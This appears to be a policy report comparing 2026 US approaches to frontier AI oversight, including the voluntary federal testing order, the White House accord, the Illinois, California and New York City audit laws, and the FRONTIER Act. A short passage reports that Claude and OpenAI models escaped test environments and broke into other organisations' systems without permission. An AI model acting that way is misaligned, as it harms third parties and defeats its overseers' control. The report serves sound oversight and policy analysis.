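President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), he brought back government review 17 months later, on 2 June 2026, but made it voluntary.

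Under President Trump's new AI executive order, national security agencies build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier proposal would have required access 90 days before public release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

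Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration completed the framework in August without disclosing the testing metrics or a starting date. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but that doesn't explain withholding the metrics and starting date. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret but publishes the hazards it tests for, its cut-offs and its results.

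The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

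### Who signed the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) dates from 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists seven signatories: Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Some lists give Musk's company as xAI and others as SpaceX, because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

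Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated the draft. The head of a company covered by the accord therefore wrote much of it, although Huang and officials helped shape it.

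Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
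- **An external auditor or evaluator:** an independent party assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from all of the above and oversee the repairs.

This structure is sensible and addresses a weakness, since most of the frameworks in the SaferAI study had no internal audit. However, the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no test, limit or penalty.

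The accord also sets almost no requirements for auditors. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits that provide very different levels of assurance, and one could even hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them.

Stan reports that the companies' deadline for hiring an auditor, forming the internal team and announcing a plan for technical safety controls is 31 December. Each company will write its own minimum internal standards for those controls, which are due a month later, so an auditor hired on time may have nothing to audit against at first. The companies also aim to hold a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

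### Speed, expertise and the freedom to back out

Voluntary measures can be adopted quickly. The accord was signed about a week after the state dinner, whereas the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027. But much of Europe's delay comes from writing technical standards, which the accord does not include.

Developers also know their systems best, and sometimes act on what they know. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord, citing safety concerns. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. Nobody outside these companies has the full logs, so any certification scheme would also need their cooperation.

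Internal safety warnings are of little use if a company's leaders ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company. Months later, its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had a safety framework, an advisory group and a board committee throughout. A certifier with the power to refuse a certificate might have made the warnings harder to dismiss, but only if it had a right to see them.

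Supporters also value the freedom to revise voluntary rules as the technology changes. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. A company can tighten a threshold the day after it finds a new danger, which a legislature can't do, but it can also loosen one just as quickly. Certification can be flexible too if the law requires companies to meet a standard and leaves the tests to a body that updates them often. The commercial AIUC-1 scheme already revises its standard every quarter.

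Voluntary rules are weakest when following them puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's framework scored highest in the SaferAI study, but two months later the company gave up its firmest promise because competitors had not made the same one. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. He may be too dismissive of voluntary work, since regulators will probably build on tests and controls that companies invented, but it would be hard to change the race with another pledge.

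The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. In the meantime, the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. At the first meeting, they could agree on a minimum assurance level for their audits, bar auditors from checking controls they helped design, and let each auditor publish the scope and main findings of its audit without the company's approval.

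## Audit laws and bills in the United States compared with certification

A certifier tests a system against a published standard and can refuse the certificate. Under an audit law, an auditor usually checks only whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework required. The auditor then writes a report, but the company needs no grade or mark to keep selling its product, so a bad report changes little unless an official acts on it.

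Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will test each new model for hacking ability and show the results to senior managers before release. The staff test a model and find that it can break into hospital networks. They tell the managers, who release it anyway. An honest auditor would report full compliance, but a certifier with a fixed limit on hacking ability would refuse the certificate.

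American laws and bills differ in how close they come to certification. The table compares the laws in Illinois, California and New York City with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives.

| Rule | Who needs a check | Who picks the checker | What the checker judges | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The developer | Whether the developer kept its legal duties | A fine, if the attorney general sues |
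| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Any company that wants a check | Risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing under these two laws |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large developers | The developer | Whether the developer followed its own framework | A fine, if a federal or state attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Very large developers | The developer, from a list of licensees | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
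| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using some hiring tools | The employer | How selection rates differ by sex and race | Nothing under this law |

### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Illinois became the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act went further than the California and New York laws by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar apart from the audits.

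SB 315 applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The developer hires the auditor and must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California analysis that also covers the Illinois law, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which also names the people who did the audit and gives their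 methods and conflicts of interest.

State officials can read the report, but the developer must publish only a high-level summary of the findings. A developer that broke three of its 48 commitments might still have "substantially complied", and a reader of the summary might not learn which three.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor is independent, but the developer still writes most of what the auditor checks, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass.

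OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that large developers find the audits acceptable, though an audit is easier to accept when it checks a company against a framework the company wrote itself. The law is still useful because an auditor with access to internal records can discover that a company skipped a test it promised to run, which outsiders could not learn from reading the framework.

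### California creates verifiers that nobody has to hire

California legislators removed AI audit requirements from four 2025 bills, including SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and objected that it lacked standards, resources and rules of conduct.

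The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 address that objection. They set rules for auditors first and leave the question of who must hire one for later.

SB 813 is the bill that Fathom, the AI safety non-profit, had backed in 2025. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committee's analysis show how much it changed:

| Version | What outside bodies would do | What a developer would gain |
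|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short | A court would presume that it took reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise |
| June 2026 | Apply a state commission's "minimum compliance" and "advanced safety" standards | A way to show that its system exceeded the legal minimum |
| Enacted | Assess risks with methods they propose themselves | A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive |

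The June version came closest to a graded scheme, with one standard for systems that met the law and another for those that substantially exceeded it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, a trade association, argued that California's definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes. Both objections had merit, although a commission can delegate technical drafting to specialists, as standards bodies do. The legislature removed the commission and both standards.

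GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants submit their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. IVOs may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but the amount can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest.

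The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The agency must also state that publishing these criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. SB 813 is closer to accreditation than to certification because the state approves the evaluators but takes no position on the systems.

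AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

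The final version is weaker on job offers than an earlier draft, which barred an auditor from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job at the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there days later. The law also bans interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but a hope of future employment is hard to prove.

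The fees could also keep small firms out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A team of six biologists might not be able to afford that, though an accounting firm easily could. The state could avoid this problem by scaling the fee to each auditor's revenue.

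A buyer also learns less from the register than from accreditation. An accreditor watches evaluators work before approving them, whereas AB 1405 mainly requires auditors to supply information and follow rules of conduct. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed even these requirements in the bill's 2025 version.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The bill would cover only catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable, material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful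 human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

A developer enters the lowest tier by starting to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Money determines the rest, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
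| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO |

A company has to meet both financial conditions to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit, unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue. Spending alone would be a better test, because a developer without customers can still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

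A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these thresholds, but not lower them. Developers need less computation each year to build models with the same abilities, so a threshold that can only go up will cover fewer dangerous models over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below 10²⁶ operations.

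The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and the developer publishes the report with redactions. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety but doesn't need a licence.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. This improves on an audit that checks only whether promises were kept, because a framework too vague to break could itself violate the law.

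### What counts as an acceptable level

Very large developers also face an assessment by a licensed IVO, which judges whether their framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is much closer to certification, because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still get a bad assessment.

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is a weak limit for a very profitable technology. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, a tenth of the benefits, so the model would pass, as it would at any accident probability below 50%.

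Suppose also that a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of the accident. The safeguard would save an expected $2.5 billion a year, but the American definition does not require it because the model already passes. The developer would have to add it under the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. The American definition also lets benefits to a company's customers outweigh deaths among people who never used the product.

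The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by writing stricter minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but a developer might challenge any that went beyond the definition. Congress would do better to set a separate limit on severe harm and require low-cost safeguards even for harm below it.

Each IVO would also propose its own tests when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would have to find the whole plan adequate, but could do so for two IVOs with different tests. A finding that Company A's safeguards are acceptable would not show whether they are better than Company B's. The bill does not provide for a grade or a mark, and it gives NIST no role in writing the tests.

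### One company's duties

Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. An imaginary developer, Northgate, has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the previous 36 months it earned $7 billion and spent $14 billion on AI, so it counts as very large. The Under Secretary licenses the first available IVO on 1 December 2027, and Northgate takes each required step on the last permitted day.

| Date | What has to happen |
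|---|---|
| 28 August 2027 | The Under Secretary issues rules on frameworks and IVO licences |
| 1 March 2028 | Northgate publishes its framework, registers and hires its first yearly auditor |
| 1 December 2028 | Northgate hires a licensed IVO |
| 1 June 2029 | The IVO sends its first report to Northgate and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 June 2029 | Northgate tells the IVO how it will fix the problems |
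| 22 June 2029 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those fixes are enough |
| 1 July 2029 | Northgate responds to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

The IVO must report at least every six months, and must send a supplemental report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The supplemental report works like the withdrawal of a certificate and is much faster than waiting for the next audit.

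Northgate must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If someone steals its model's weights, it has 72 hours to report the theft, even if nobody gets hurt. The California and New York laws would not require a report in that case.

Northgate can face a fine of up to $1 million for each day it violates a duty. Its revenue averages about $6.4 million a day, so it would notice the fine but could afford it.

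The timetable would not stop Northgate from releasing a model on 2 June, the day after a damning report. Northgate has to describe its response to the recommended fixes, but the bill does not directly require it to carry them out, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some compulsory. By contrast, if a model could not be sold without a certifier's approval, the certifier could block the sale by withholding approval.

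### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

The bill has a stronger remedy for an imminent catastrophic risk. If the IVO decides that a model poses one, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model.

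Suppose the Secretary serves Northgate with a provisional order on 15 June 2029. Northgate has until 25 June to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by 30 July, but the Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days and renew that on fresh findings. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million a day, more than Northgate's average daily revenue. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

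The time limits and written reasons would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other powers on other grounds, so it is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

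The gap between the recommended fixes and an emergency order is wide. An IVO might think a model's safeguards are seriously inadequate without believing that a catastrophe is "present or impending". The government could then fine Northgate for missing paperwork but could not use its emergency power to keep the model off the market. A certification scheme could cover such cases, because a certifier can refuse or restrict a certificate long before an emergency.

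### How the bill changed, and its rivals in the Senate

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have made CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, responsible for licensing IVOs. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also included several other bipartisan bills, one of which would have given CAISI a legal basis. The FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's rules on catastrophic risk but leaves out most of its other provisions.

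| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Very large developers only |
| What the IVO checks | Both compliance and adequacy | Adequacy; a separate auditor checks compliance |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
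| State laws it would block | Those aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The details of the draft come from a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Moving licensing away from CAISI separates the licensing officer from the testing specialists, which could leave the officer with too little expertise. The new bill allows expert panels to advise on licences but does not require the officer to follow their advice.

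Limiting IVOs to the very large tier makes sense while there are few qualified evaluators. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry had objected to the draft's auditing rules, so the change may also make the bill easier to pass.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction. The bill was still in committee in September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed by then.

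Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that did not take part could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would instead let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules.

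The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has the strongest sanction of these proposals, but it only requires developers to take part in the tests and sets no score they must reach. The tests would still produce direct evidence about each model, which an audit of a framework may not.

### New York City's test of compulsory audits

New York City has required AI audits since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have had them independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools.

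The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

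For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others could decide that their tools were exempt, because the city's rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or carry more weight than any other factor. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters give the score less weight, and outsiders have no way to check. The researchers therefore called the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

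Official findings make the low count look more like a failure of enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

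The main problem was detecting violations, not the size of the fines. The department relied mostly on complaints, and a rejected candidate rarely knows that an employer used a tool, let alone skipped an audit. Fines for a repeated violation can reach $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year for one tool.

The frontier laws should avoid part of this problem because they cover so few companies. The Illinois attorney general could list the likely developers and ask each for its report. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered large developers. A company could still claim that its model used slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, so regulators need to be able to inspect computing records as well as audit reports.

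### The case for licensed private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes partly from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to no one. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators but could choose which.

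Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for frontier AI. He prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law because verifiers can adapt as methods improve. Fathom, a non-profit, also supports the bill. It takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, so it lacks the direct commercial interest that some audit firms have.

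A standards body can revise its tests, so it avoids the inflexibility that is a good argument against putting test scores in a statute. Shared tests also let buyers compare results. The two approaches can work together if every verifier runs the standards body's tests and adds some of its own.

Competition between verifiers is riskier than competition between ordinary suppliers, because the customer may want a lenient verifier. Bova, Di Stefano and Han used game theory to model a regulatory market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warned against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators looked, leaving the regulators little reason to improve. They recommended rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from any that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

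The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look carefully. It may also encourage them to protect their licences by recommending every fix they can think of, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

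The threat also works only if somebody discovers the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years by luck. The Under Secretary has the power to order extra assessments, and could use it to have a second IVO repeat a sample of the first one's work.

Victims would have little power to punish a careless IVO. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. If an IVO reported tests it never ran, and criminals then used the model to do $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the victims could not sue it. The bill bans such false statements but sets no fine for them, so the main penalty would be the loss of the licence. Immunity for honest mistakes is reasonable, but it should not extend to wilful misconduct.

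### The loss of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The ban explicitly covers certification as a condition of developing or releasing a model, so no state could make certification compulsory for these risks.

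Obernolte presents this as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A company that trains one model for the whole country gains little safety from filing three similar reports. The federal bill is also stricter than the state laws in several ways, including its emergency orders and its check on adequacy.

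The states acted first, and Congress has not yet passed a replacement for their laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which suggests that blocking state laws without a federal standard is very unpopular. The FRONTIER Act would set a standard, but its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. California might be unable to enforce its existing requirements during that year. Congress could fix this by keeping each state requirement in force until the matching federal one begins.

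States could still regulate how employers and other users deploy AI, protect children, and set conditions for the systems they buy. A state could therefore refuse to buy an uncertified coding agent. California's SB 813 would probably also survive, since it puts no duties on developers.

### Testing by the government

Government staff could run the tests instead of private verifiers, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose. Officials do not need repeat business from developers, can give every model the same test, and can use classified information about weapons that a private firm may not have. The disadvantages are low public salaries, slow hiring and political pressure on the results. CAISI's budget of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 would pay for roughly ten audits at AAL-2, the moderate level.

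Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something between an audit law and certification. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, so the test result would have the same effect as a certificate.

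Aviation also shows the risks of delegating certification. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a House committee found in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much and failed to oversee Boeing properly. Licensed AI verifiers would at least work for firms separate from the developers, but officials who never test a model themselves would struggle to tell whether a verifier was careful. The government should therefore keep enough specialists to repeat the most important tests, such as those for biological weapons, even if private firms do most of the testing.
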